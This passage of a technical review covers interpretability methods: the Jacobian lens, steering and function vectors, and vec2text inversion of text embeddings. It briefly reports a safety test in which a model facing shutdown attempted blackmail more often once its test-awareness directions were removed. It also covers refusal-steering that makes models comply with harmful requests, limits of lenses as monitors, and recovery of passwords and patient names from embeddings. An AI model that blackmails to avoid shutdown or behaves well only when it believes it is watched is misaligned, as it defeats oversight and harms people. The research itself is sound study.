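The gap between 59% and 5% comes from a test in which Gurnee and colleagues scaled every change to the same size. The readable part has 6.5% of the variance, so it is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and equal scaling enlarges it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The gap therefore shows that the readable directions have a much larger effect than the remainder at equal size, not that they have twelve times the effect in normal operation. The last row of the table is better evidence about the remainder, whose small effect on the answer disappeared when it could no longer influence the readable coordinates.

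Lens vectors should also do best when the task is to name a word, since they are defined by their effect on output words. Two-step questions are a harder test. Gurnee's team found a direction for the unspoken concept in these questions by averaging activations over prompts that imply it in different ways. The readable part, now a combination of 25 lens vectors, held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance. Over 90 questions, swapping the readable part produced the matching new answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the team held the readable coordinates fixed.

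One possible objection is that the vector for "spider" already contains some "8", so swapping it for "ant" directly inserts some "6". If so, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should work at the same depth. But on average, swapping intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model. The invited reviewer finds this convincing for Claude, but reports that in Qwen the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so the objection still stands for those.

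**The part that the lens leaves unread can still affect the output.** Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages with lines of a fixed width. The model continued them with line breaks at about the right column, although the lens showed no numbers. Replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't change the line break. When they asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. So when the model was breaking lines, it used the line length in a form that the lens couldn't read.

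A readout can also change while the remainder doesn't. When the model was told to imagine that some JavaScript was Python, "python" ranked higher in the lens, but the output of a separate probe for Python code, with the probe's readable part removed, hardly changed. On real past-tense sentences, a tense probe responded strongly while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. A word in the lens may therefore describe what the model is considering rather than what the text is, and a word's absence doesn't mean the information is missing.

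*J-Space* points out that variance doesn't translate directly into an amount of information, so 6% of the variance may not be 6% of the information. The share also depends on how many lens vectors are allowed, since a large enough combination could reproduce almost any activation, as with Ju and colleagues' sums of token embeddings. The limit of about 25 has some basis, because past that number, adding another lens vector typically improved the fit to an activation less than random directions did.

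### When a swap fails

A concept can be readable and still hard to control. Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked for different facts about them. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, success varied by category, from 42 of 48 trials for countries to none of 48 for number words.

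Swaps mostly failed where the original word had matched the activation only weakly. Either the model handles small numbers outside the readable part, or its directions for them differ from the lens vectors for number words. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. When the match is weak, a failed swap is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

Interventions on longer outputs are harder to interpret. In one safety test, for example, a model discovered compromising information about an executive who planned to shut it down. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180. They conclude that the model's awareness of the test had helped keep it from blackmail.

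The invited reviewer suggests that removing the directions may have worked partly by stopping the model from writing words like "test", since a model that hasn't written that it is in a test may reason differently. The directions would still be causes of the behavior, but they wouldn't have to represent an unspoken belief, as the first explanation requires.

### What the lens cannot name

The lens has one direction per token, so it can only name concepts that fit into a single token. Gurnee and colleagues found "prompt injection" as two separate words and "blackmail" as the fragment "black". A reader has to infer the concept from these pieces and may get it wrong.

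They tried to fill this gap with directions for about 12,700 whole words, each based on passages that lead up to the word. The new directions found longer words about as reliably as short ones, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer words. But like the tuned lens, the new directions sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, and a few words turned up in many unrelated texts.

Even a complete list of words would not show how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a question about how many legs a spider has or to a story about eight spiders. Some readouts also make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues say this is not typical in the middle layers, but they haven't measured how often it happens. They also can't tell whether the cause is noise, a concept without a single-token name, or a failure to recognize something real.

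In Sonnet 4.5, the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. In the last layers, it mainly shows the next token. In the first third, its output is mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers don't yet contain anything that can be put into words or whether the lens fails to decode it.

Finally, the lens misses computations that don't pass through the readable part. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order. Swapping 21 or 42 for another number changed the answer as the arithmetic requires. But swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition apparently took place outside the part the lens can read. The lens could also miss a harmful behavior that training had made automatic, which is why Gurnee's team don't consider it sufficient for monitoring a model.

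### A replication on Qwen and a failure on GPT-2

The invited reviewer and two students fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 texts. They excluded the first four tokens of each text because the activations there were unusually long. They reproduced several of the experiments and found that the lens took little compute to build. On a larger Qwen model with 397 billion weights, fitting the lens on four texts took about an hour on eight GPUs and gave reasonable results, though they checked these less thoroughly.

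They also found that the lens sometimes shows Chinese phrases, which the original paper doesn't report. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence". These appeared where the kind of text was unclear, for example at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line", and words for "song" or "poem" soon followed. Steering against the phrases made the model worse at identifying the context. The reviewer calls this preliminary, since steering can also damage a model generally. If the finding is confirmed, the lens can sometimes show what task the model is performing as well as the facts it is using, and what the lens shows depends partly on the vocabulary.

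Overall, the reviewer considers the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them, partly because there is little data on how often it shows concepts that aren't there.

The Jacobian lens did much worse in an independent test on GPT-2. Over 60 prompts, the test compared how highly the two lenses ranked the model's own next-token prediction at each layer. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer, the Jacobian lens was ahead by one place, with a median rank of 220 against 221. In the small model's early layers, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens's median rank was never worse than 43.

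A programming error is an unlikely explanation. With the identity matrix in place of $J_\ell$, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives it computed matched direct measurements. Fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 didn't help.

But Gurnee and colleagues had already found the Jacobian lens to be the worst of the three at ranking the next token, so the GPT-2 result agrees with the original paper on this point. On the web-spinning prompt, a lens that returned "spider" would score lower on this task than one that returned "8", even though the Jacobian lens is meant to return "spider".

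The test also scored the tokens one to five places further on, which seems closer to the lens's purpose. The Jacobian lens did worse again, by 8 to 9 nats in the small model, so it gave those tokens several thousand times less probability. In the medium model, the gap grew from about 5 nats for the nearest token to about 7 for the furthest.

Yan and colleagues break down the lens's average over future outputs into predictions a short way ahead and a sparse set of concepts, so the near future should matter to some extent. But the next five tokens of a text include many words like "of" and "the", and an unspoken concept may never appear among them. A fairer test would use questions that have a known intermediate step and that GPT-2 can answer, though there may not be many that very small models can answer.

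The GPT-2 test shows that the standard recipe can produce a poor fit. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved the lens's typical early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400. A few unusual positions had evidently distorted the average. Gurnee's team saw no meaningful benefit from such exclusions on Sonnet 4.5, so researchers need to check the recipe on each model. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less for a better lens to correct.

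**Rank scores can also reward a lens for favoring common tokens.** In GPT-2, the last step of decoding adds a fixed bonus to each token's score, regardless of the activation. This bonus had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so common tokens start near the top, and they are also the most likely to be correct. Removing the bonus worsened the median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still had the better median rank, but the original absolute ranks reflected token frequency more than the quality of either lens.

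The flaw nearly produced a false success. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But its top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts.

### The last step can change the list

Even with a fixed $J_\ell$, the readout depends on the normalization and unembedding matrix that follow it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, took a lens fitted to the base version of Olmo-3-7B and applied it to versions from three successive stages of further training. Dalton read the activations at 30 places where a model adds a carried digit, once with each version's own normalization and unembedding matrix and once with the base model's. The table gives the median rank of the number that came next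 in the text.

| Version after | Carried digit, own last step | Carried digit, base last step | Result, own last step | Result, base last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,136 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference training | 33,643 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49,591 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The two readings use the same activations and the same lens map, but different last steps. Using each version's own last step would suggest that training had hidden the carried digit, whereas with the base model's last step, the reading of that digit hardly changes. The choice of last step makes little difference for the result of the addition, so a check at one position doesn't guarantee that the reading at another is reliable.

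This matters whenever researchers compare a model before and after training. For instance, on text about a painkiller overdose, Gurnee and colleagues found "dangerous" in the trained model but "pain" and "feels" in the base model. Readers of such a comparison need to know which version of the model was used for the map and which for the last step. Refitting the lens for each version would avoid the mismatch that Dalton found.

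The base model's last step isn't necessarily the right one. Dalton selected places where the carry had a strong effect, and good ranks again depend on predicting the next token. In "8 + 1 (carry) = 9", the top five tokens just before the 1 were all forms of "carry", which sensibly describes what the model was doing, even though "1" ranked only 82nd.

In "6 + 8 + 1 = 15", the lens gave 14 a higher probability than 15 for every version, including the base model. The lens may have detected a real intermediate result, since 14 is the sum without the carry, or it may have returned a number close to 15. To find out, one would have to replace 14 inside the model and see whether the answer changes to match.

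## Steering vectors that work but decode to nothing

Each direction of the Jacobian lens corresponds to one token, which labels it. Steering vectors have no such label because researchers choose them for their effect on behavior. That effect can depend on layers that a readout of the vector skips, so a vector that steers a model well may not decode to meaningful words.

### From two sets of prompts to a list of words

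Researchers often make steering vectors as Nadaf did, by subtracting one average activation from another. For refusal, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, took the averages over 128 harmful requests ($\bar h_\ell^{+}$) and 128 harmless ones ($\bar h_\ell^{-}$) at a chosen layer $\ell$ and position, then added a multiple of the difference $s$:

$$s = \bar h_\ell^{+} - \bar h_\ell^{-}, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha s$$

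Adding the vector with a positive $\alpha$ makes the model refuse harmless requests, while a negative $\alpha$ makes it comply with harmful ones. The subtraction cancels what the two sets of requests share but keeps every difference between them, intended or not. If the harmful requests were also longer on average, the vector would partly reflect length.

The usual way to read a steering vector is to apply the logit lens to it as if it were an activation. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes such projections as a direct way to interpret an internal vector's content, though the caveat about coordinates applies here too. Steering vectors are also harder to read this way because normalization discards their length, which matters for steering, and because the model only ever processes them added to an activation.

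People tend to conclude that a vector captured the intended concept if it decodes to a sensible list of words, and that something went wrong if the list makes no sense. Nadaf warns that the second conclusion would lead practitioners to reject vectors that work.

### Rebuilding a function vector from its words

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for what they call function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without any instruction or examples.

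They gave the model prompts with worked examples of a task and recorded the average output of each attention head (one of several that work in parallel in an attention block). They then shuffled the answers so the examples no longer demonstrated the task, put back the average output of one head at a time, and measured how much the correct answer's probability recovered. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they added up the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect. Adding this sum about a third of the way through the model raised its accuracy on words given without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks.

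For most tasks, the function vector's top tokens were of the right kind. To test whether these words were enough, Todd and colleagues trained new vectors to decode to the same probabilities as the original. One version matched only the top 100 tokens, and the other matched all of the roughly 50,000 in the vocabulary. The table gives percent accuracy on bare words.

| Task | Some top tokens | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 | Rebuilt from all |
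|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "lesser", "counterpart" | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalize | "Vanilla", "Copy" | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country to capital | "Moscow", "Bangkok" | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | "masc", "embr" | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Present to past | "received", "changed" | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Singular to plural | "cards", "stocks" | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

On four of the six tasks, the vector rebuilt from 100 tokens had almost no effect. One of these is the past-tense task, even though its top words describe the task well. The capitals task is the main exception, although both rebuilt vectors varied a lot between runs on it.

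The French vector's top tokens are meaningless fragments, but its scores across all tokens were enough to rebuild a vector that worked almost as well as the original. There are many more tokens than dimensions, so exact scores for all of them would nearly determine a vector's direction. The projection loses little apart from the vector's length, and most of the loss comes from reading only the top tokens.

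*AlgoTrace* (2025) repeated the 100-token test with vectors for reasoning steps. The rebuilt vectors were weaker in almost all cases, though for one vector the top tokens seemed to capture the effect.

### Steerable against decodable

Nadaf compared steering with decoding on a larger scale, using 12 tasks and six models: the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The tasks ranged from plurals and translation to spelling words backwards, and each had eight differently worded prompts. Steering counted as successful if the right answer appeared within the next few tokens. The reported accuracy for each prompt wording comes from the layer and steering strength that worked best.

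To test decodability, Nadaf ran the model without steering, applied the logit lens at every layer, and checked whether the answer's first token was among the top ten. An accuracy above 0.10 counted as success for either method, which sorts the 72 combinations of task and model as follows:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

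Nadaf found more cases where steering worked but the lens missed the answer than cases where the lens found it but steering failed, although Nadaf had expected the second kind. In the most extreme case, naming a country's capital in the base Llama model, steering reached an accuracy of 0.880, while the logit lens and a tuned lens both scored 0.056 at their best layer.

In a separate analysis, Nadaf projected the steering vectors themselves. Even vectors with more than 90% accuracy had top tokens such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to any item in the task. This measure is strict, since a list full of plural nouns would score zero if none of them were among the task's 90 answers. But the examples are fragments rather than near misses, so strictness can't fully explain the low scores.

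Nadaf presents this as a replication of the function-vector result, but it goes further, because Todd and colleagues mostly found words of the right kind. The results may differ because Todd and colleagues kept only the heads that carry the task, while Nadaf's vectors include everything that distinguishes a prompt with worked examples from one without. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports mostly diffuse projections for task vectors in three Llama models, with occasional hints about format, such as punctuation tokens for an instruction to avoid commas.

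### How much of the result holds up

The two-by-two table compares a model's behavior under steering with what its activations contain without steering. Without steering or examples, the base Llama model named the right capital only 8% of the time. The logit lens at the last layer is the model's own output, so a low score there mainly confirms that the model wasn't going to answer and isn't evidence that the lens failed to detect an answer.

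The counts also depend on how steering is scored. Nadaf defines success by the mean accuracy over the eight wordings, but the published counts match the accuracy of the best wording. For capitals in the base Llama model, the mean is 0.665, and single wordings range from 0.22 to 0.88. With the mean accuracies from Nadaf's appendix, 53 cases are both steerable and decodable, 9 are only steerable, 8 are only decodable, and 2 are neither. The published imbalance of 10 only steerable cases to 3 only decodable ones nearly disappears. Three of the eight only decodable cases come from a sentiment task, where the lens only has to distinguish positive from negative. The threshold matters less for the only steerable cases, although two of the published ten had lens scores of 0.08 and 0.09.

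The lens test also seems to miss answers the model gives. Nadaf repeated the reading with the steering vector added. For capitals in the base Llama model, the right first token was among the top ten in at most 7.8% of cases, at any later layer and with any wording. Nadaf takes this as a sign that the vector works through a channel the lens can't detect. A hidden channel can't explain the result at the last layer, where the lens shows the output itself and the steered model was right up to 88% of the time. The model may have written something else before the answer, or the test may have used the wrong version of the token, since many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it.

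In other cases steering had a clear effect. In the Mistral chat model, a vector for naming an object's color raised the lens's score from 0.012 to 0.918. This was one of the ten cases where the lens had found nothing without steering.

The tuned lens adds little support. Nadaf's version can rescale and shift each coordinate but can't mix coordinates, so it could not undo the quarter turn in the earlier "spider" example. It closed only one of 14 gaps (the main table lists ten) and made readings slightly worse on most models. For capitals, the best layer was the last one, where a tuned lens has nothing to correct.

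Finally, Nadaf trained a small neural network to predict answers from the unsteered activations. In five of the ten cases, it clearly outperformed a network trained on shuffled answers. For capitals in the base Llama model, the right answer was among its top ten predictions 40% of the time, compared with 13% for the shuffled version. So the activations contained at least some information in a form that the lenses couldn't decode.

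The other five cases are weaker evidence of absence than Nadaf suggests. Three of them concern colors, and there are only about eight colors, so ten guesses cover them all and the comparison is uninformative. The network was also poor at producing words it hadn't seen in training. It scored zero on plurals in the two Gemma models, while the plain logit lens scored 0.80 and 0.90.

A vector can steer reliably even when its own top tokens are meaningless, and steering can succeed even when the answer isn't readable in the unsteered model. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that steering generally leaves no readable trace.

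### Instructions instead of answers

A vector for naming capitals has to produce "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy. Since the same vector goes into both prompts, it can't contain the answer. At most it could make all capitals more likely, while the rest of the model determines which one is produced. That would fit Todd and colleagues' list of "Moscow" and "Bangkok".

It need not name even the category. Suppose one coordinate $c$ is 1 when the text calls for a capital, another coordinate $f$ is 1 when the text is about France, and a later layer adds

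$$\max(0,\; c + f - 1)$$

to the score for "Paris". Setting $c$ to 1 produces "Paris" in a text about France and has no effect on that score elsewhere. If the unembedding matrix ignores $c$, projecting the steering vector gives every token the same score, although the vector controls the answer.

Todd and colleagues give two reasons to think that function vectors work in this way. One concerns antonyms. If a fixed vector $v$ turned the embedding $w$ of "big" into the embedding $w'$ of "small", and the reverse, then

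$$w + v = w' \quad \text{and} \quad w' + v = w,$$

which together imply that $2v = 0$. No single offset can swap opposites, but a single function vector made the model do so. The other reason is that function vectors had almost no effect when added in late layers. A vector that directly favored the answer's tokens should work there too, whereas one that triggers a computation needs layers that can still carry it out. Nadaf's best layers for capitals in the base Llama model were also early, averaging 6.5 out of 32.

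Cheng and colleagues traced what happens next for refusal. An attention head computes scores that determine which positions it reads from, and values that determine what it copies from them. When they held all the attention scores at their unsteered levels, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance, averaged over three model families. The vector therefore acts mostly through what the heads copy. If steering adds $s$ at every position, a head with attention weights $a_j$ outputs (leaving out normalization)

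$$\sum_j a_j (h_j + s)\,W_V W_O = \sum_j a_j h_j\,W_V W_O + s\,W_V W_O$$

because the weights sum to one. Here $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's own matrices. Each head thus adds its own transformed copy of the vector, whatever it attends to. Cheng and colleagues found that breaking down the effect on the heads in this way revealed readable concepts even where the steering vector itself was unreadable. They studied only refusal, but the result suggests decoding what the next layers make of a vector as well as the vector itself.

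*Steer-to-Detect* (2026) trains a steering vector in Llama-3-8B to help distinguish human-written from machine-written text, and directly compares the vector's words with its effect. On 512 pairs of texts, the tokens that the vector pointed towards were a poor guide to the tokens whose scores changed. The same vector also affected the last layer differently for human-written and machine-written texts, so a single list of words can't describe its effect.

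### Many vectors with one effect

Different vectors can also have the same effect. For small changes, steering with $s$ changes the model's output on a prompt $x$ by about $\alpha J(x)s$, where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a direction $v_0$ that this matrix sends to zero. For any number $\beta$,

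$$J(x)(s + \beta v_0) = J(x)s + \beta J(x)v_0 = J(x)s$$

so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as $s$. Their words can still differ. As $\beta$ grows, the projection of $s + \beta v_0$ approaches that of $v_0$, which does nothing. The argument has limits, because it holds only for small changes and requires a direction with no effect on any relevant prompt. It's unclear how common such directions are in real models.

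An earlier experiment, which Nadaf cites, found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that each made a small chat model write code. The search started from one such vector and looked for others that were at right angles to all the previous ones and produced similar activations eight layers later.

No single word could label all 800 vectors, though each could still lean towards a different programming word. If the vectors are exactly orthogonal, their squared cosines with any one token's direction add up to at most 1. At most 11 of them could then have a cosine of 0.3 or more with the same token, and the typical cosine could be at most about 0.035, compared with about 0.022 for a random direction in this model's 2,048 dimensions.

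The new vectors weren't fully interchangeable with the original, however. They were much longer, and some lost their effect when the experimenter shortened them to the original's length. They may have been unusual inputs that happen to push later layers into the same state, rather than 800 ways the model normally represents code.

Other evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues made refusal vectors by three methods. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet at least 90% of the connections through which they acted were the same. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) made vectors for five traits, including autonomy and persistence. The vectors were nearly orthogonal, but their effects overlapped, and all seemed to change how independently the model acted. Naming each vector after the trait it was made for would have been misleading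 about what it did.

However, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained two vectors at right angles to one that improves a model's mathematics, and neither improved it as much. Some effects may be easier than others to reproduce with a vector in a different direction.

### When the words do name the effect

How well a steering vector decodes depends partly on how it is made. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares several methods on the same targets. For code that handles dates, the usual difference of averages in Qwen3-8B decoded to words meaning "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while the paper's own method gave the date-handling tokens "=datetime", "_utc" and ".strftime". For surprise in Gemma-2-9B, both methods gave related words, though the new method's list was more consistent. These are two illustrative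 examples, and the paper notes that the projections don't measure how token probabilities change during generation.

A vector can also decode to readable words because of how it was initialized, as with soft prompts. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trains input vectors that each impose one requirement, such as answering in French. The word nearest the French vector is "French", with a cosine similarity of 0.44 to 0.52. But each vector started as the average embedding of the words in its instruction, and the paper attributes the resemblance to this. Another vector, trained to combine two requirements, started at zero and ended up near no interpretable words.

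The best evidence for a decoded word comes from Sinii and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one vector at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last layer's vector pointed most strongly towards the token "To", with a cosine of 0.37. Across 1,000 prompts, it also raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other token, mainly as the first word of the response. When they removed the vector and instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

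In Llama-3.1-8B, the words were "Step" and "final", with a cosine of at most 0.12. Adding "Step" to the prompt helped here too, and it helped more than the vector did when the model always chose its most likely token. A word can therefore be the right one even if it aligns only weakly with the vector, but this became clear only when the word was tested in the prompt in place of the vector.

These vectors are readable because no layers follow them. They can only favor the same tokens at every step, which is what an unembedding projection measures. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), vectors trained for high layers also decode to clear words, in this case words of contrast and reconsideration, but they steer worse than vectors for lower and middle layers, whose words are diffuse. Adjusting the steering to the input helped at the high layers, which suggests that a fixed vector there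 is too inflexible. If so, the most readable vectors may often be less useful for steering.

For vectors in earlier layers, one can skip the projection and measure which tokens become more likely when the model runs with the vector. Sinii and colleagues did this for the second-to-last layer, where the Qwen vector improved accuracy more than the last-layer vector had. The second-to-last-layer vector made the model more likely to write "calculations" in place of "solution", and to start a comment in Python code instead of continuing a sentence. The result is still a list of single tokens, but it includes the last layer's effect on the vector.

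## Recovering text from a sentence embedding

Unlike a steering vector, a sentence embedding comes from one particular text, so its decoding can be right or wrong. Anyone with access to the embedding model can check a decoding without seeing the original, by embedding the decoded text and comparing the result with the vector. The best-known inversion method, vec2text, uses this check at every step of its search.

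### Guess, re-embed, correct

Let $\phi$ be the embedding model and $e = \phi(x)$ the vector of an unknown text $x$. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, look for the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with $e$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} \cos\big(\phi(x),\, e\big)$$

Nobody can try every text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{144}$ texts of 32 tokens. Vec2text therefore uses two trained language models and works in steps:

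1. The first model, the inverter, turns $e$ into an initial guess.
2. The embedding model embeds the guess, which gives a vector $\hat{e}$.
3. The second model, the corrector, receives $e$, $\hat{e}$, the difference $e - \hat{e}$ and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times in the original experiments.

Morris and colleagues trained both models on 5 million Wikipedia passages, so they knew the original text for every training vector. The strongest version of the search tracks several guesses at once, corrects each one in several ways, and keeps the results whose embeddings are closest to $e$.

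One of their examples is a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass. The table shows the details in each guess.

| Guess | Date of birth | Place of birth | Occupation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| Second | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| Third | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
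| Fourth | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

Only the fourth guess is exactly right. The third is missing a comma and the second has the wrong day and town, but both score 0.99 after rounding.

Most of the method's accuracy comes from re-embedding each guess. In a separate comparison without the wider search, a corrector that was given the embedding of its latest guess recovered 52.0% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 4.2% for one that wasn't. The first guess matters much less. After 20 rounds, the method recovered 50.0% of texts when it started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess. The details must therefore come mostly from the vector rather than from the first guess.

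### From 92% to 8%

In 2023, Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts (roughly 25 words each) from their embeddings. The texts came from the same kind of source as the training data, and the embedding model was GTR-base, an open model for search. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the released inverters and correctors. They didn't train new ones, so they tested whether the published models work as described, not whether another training run would do as well.

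| Embedding model and text | Exact, 2023 | Exact, 2025 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens, first guess | 0% | 0% | 0.91 |
| GTR-base, 32 tokens, full search | 92.0% | 94.0% | 0.99 |
| OpenAI's ada-002, about 81 tokens, first guess | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.95–0.96 |
| OpenAI's ada-002, about 81 tokens, full search | 8.0% | 8.1% | 0.99 |

At a similarity of 0.99, 92% of texts were recovered exactly in one case but only 8% in the other. Similarities from different embedding models aren't directly comparable, and those from ada-002 seem to run high, since even first guesses that shared only about half their words with the original averaged 0.95. The longer texts also had more words to get wrong. Most of the reconstructions were still close, with about 84% of their words correct.

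Both released inverters worked best near the text lengths they were trained for, so shorter text is not always easier to recover. The ada-002 inverter trained for texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts when Seputis and colleagues tested it. Morris and colleagues had reported 60.9%, but they used a separate inverter for short texts, which they never released.

Small changes to the vector also disrupt the method. Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in GTR-base embeddings. Search quality fell by about 2%, but the reconstructions' BLEU score, which measures overlap in short word sequences, fell to 13% of its original value. Seputis and colleagues confirmed the pattern and tried rounding each number to 8 bits. Across five document collections, rounding left search about as good as before but lowered BLEU from 36–63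 to 16–27.

This shows that the inverters are fragile, but the information may still be in the embedding. Morris and colleagues trained theirs only on clean embeddings and noted that an attacker might adapt. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes such an attack and reports promising reconstructions. The attack first removes the noise with a network trained only on noisy embeddings. Rounding doesn't necessarily prevent an exact check of a guessed text, because anyone who knows the rounding rule can apply it to the guess's embedding. Random noise does prevent it, because even the true text no longer gives a perfect match.

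Seputis and colleagues also tried to recover leaked passwords, 1,000 at each of three strengths. From ada-002 embeddings, they recovered 36% of the easy ones (such as "mafia4"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The GTR-base inverter recovered none exactly, although its score for overlapping tokens was about the same on easy and medium passwords. It may have recovered only parts of some passwords or added extra text to them.

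The successes are few, but they are strong evidence that the recovered words come from the vector. A language model that ignored the vector could write a plausible sentence about the weather and get some of the words right, but it would almost never produce a particular stranger's password.

### Commercial embeddings in 2026

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text for two commercial embedding models and for GTR-base. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long, allowed at most five corrections, and did not use the wider search. The first three columns give the percentage of exact matches, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. The last column gives the range across the models of BERTScore F1, which uses another language model to compare two texts' tokens in context and rates their similarity from 0 to 100.

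| Text | GTR-base | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 | 93.7–97.9 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 | 92.5–95.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 | 88.7–91.5 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 | 87.4–90.7 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 | 47.1–67.7 |

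The figures for GTR-base are far below 92%, but the two studies used different texts, training data and amounts of search. More corrections might raise all of these rates. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the ranking of the embedding models could change with retraining.

The health-related texts are mostly questions that anyone might ask, not medical records, and were chosen by keywords such as "symptom" and "vaccine". Many share an opening such as "What are the symptoms of", which a decoder can learn to supply without the vector. The name of the disease still has to come from the vector, so familiar phrasing can't explain all of the 47.4%. Running the decoder with the wrong embeddings could show how much it does explain, but Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they didn't include such a baseline.

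That gap matters even more for the BERTScores. Every prose category scored above 87 for every model, but without the score for two unrelated questions, it's hard to say how good 87 is. Wikipedia passages recovered from GTR-base embeddings scored 87.4, though only 9% matched the original exactly.

### Fluent text with the wrong details

The inverter learns which texts are likely as well as how to decode the vector. When it can't recover a detail from the vector, it tends to fill in something common. In an example from the vec2text code library, the original text places a student at "Cornell Tech". The first guess and the result after 20 corrections both have "Cornell University", and only the wider search restores "Tech".

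An invented example shows how a preference for common text can outweigh the vector. Suppose the original is "Please give Marta Kowalczyk 15 mg at 8 pm", and the reconstruction is "Please give Maria Kowalczyk 10 mg at 8 pm". Suppose also that whatever the inverter can read from the vector favors 15 over 10 by two to one, but that "10 mg" is five times as common as "15 mg" in its training text. Combining the two gives

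$$\frac{\Pr(10 \mid e)}{\Pr(15 \mid e)} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{5}{1} = 2.5$$

so the inverter gives the wrong dose a probability of about 71%, leaving other doses aside. Seven of the nine words are right, the sentence is perfectly fluent, and its similarity might well be 0.99. But it names the wrong patient and the wrong dose.

A cosine of 0.99 leaves more room for such errors than it seems to. The component of a vector perpendicular to its reconstruction is then $\sqrt{1 - 0.99^2}$, or about 14%, of the vector's length, and a name or a number may affect the embedding by no more than that.

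Real errors don't all follow this pattern. Morris and colleagues found that their method recovered common words better than rare ones, which fits the pattern, but it also changed the name "Arntson" in a clinical note to "Arpson", which is hardly more common. In those notes, which contained invented patient names, correction raised the share of full names recovered from 11% in the first guesses to 89%, although the method reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly. Specialized medical terms were harder to recover than names.

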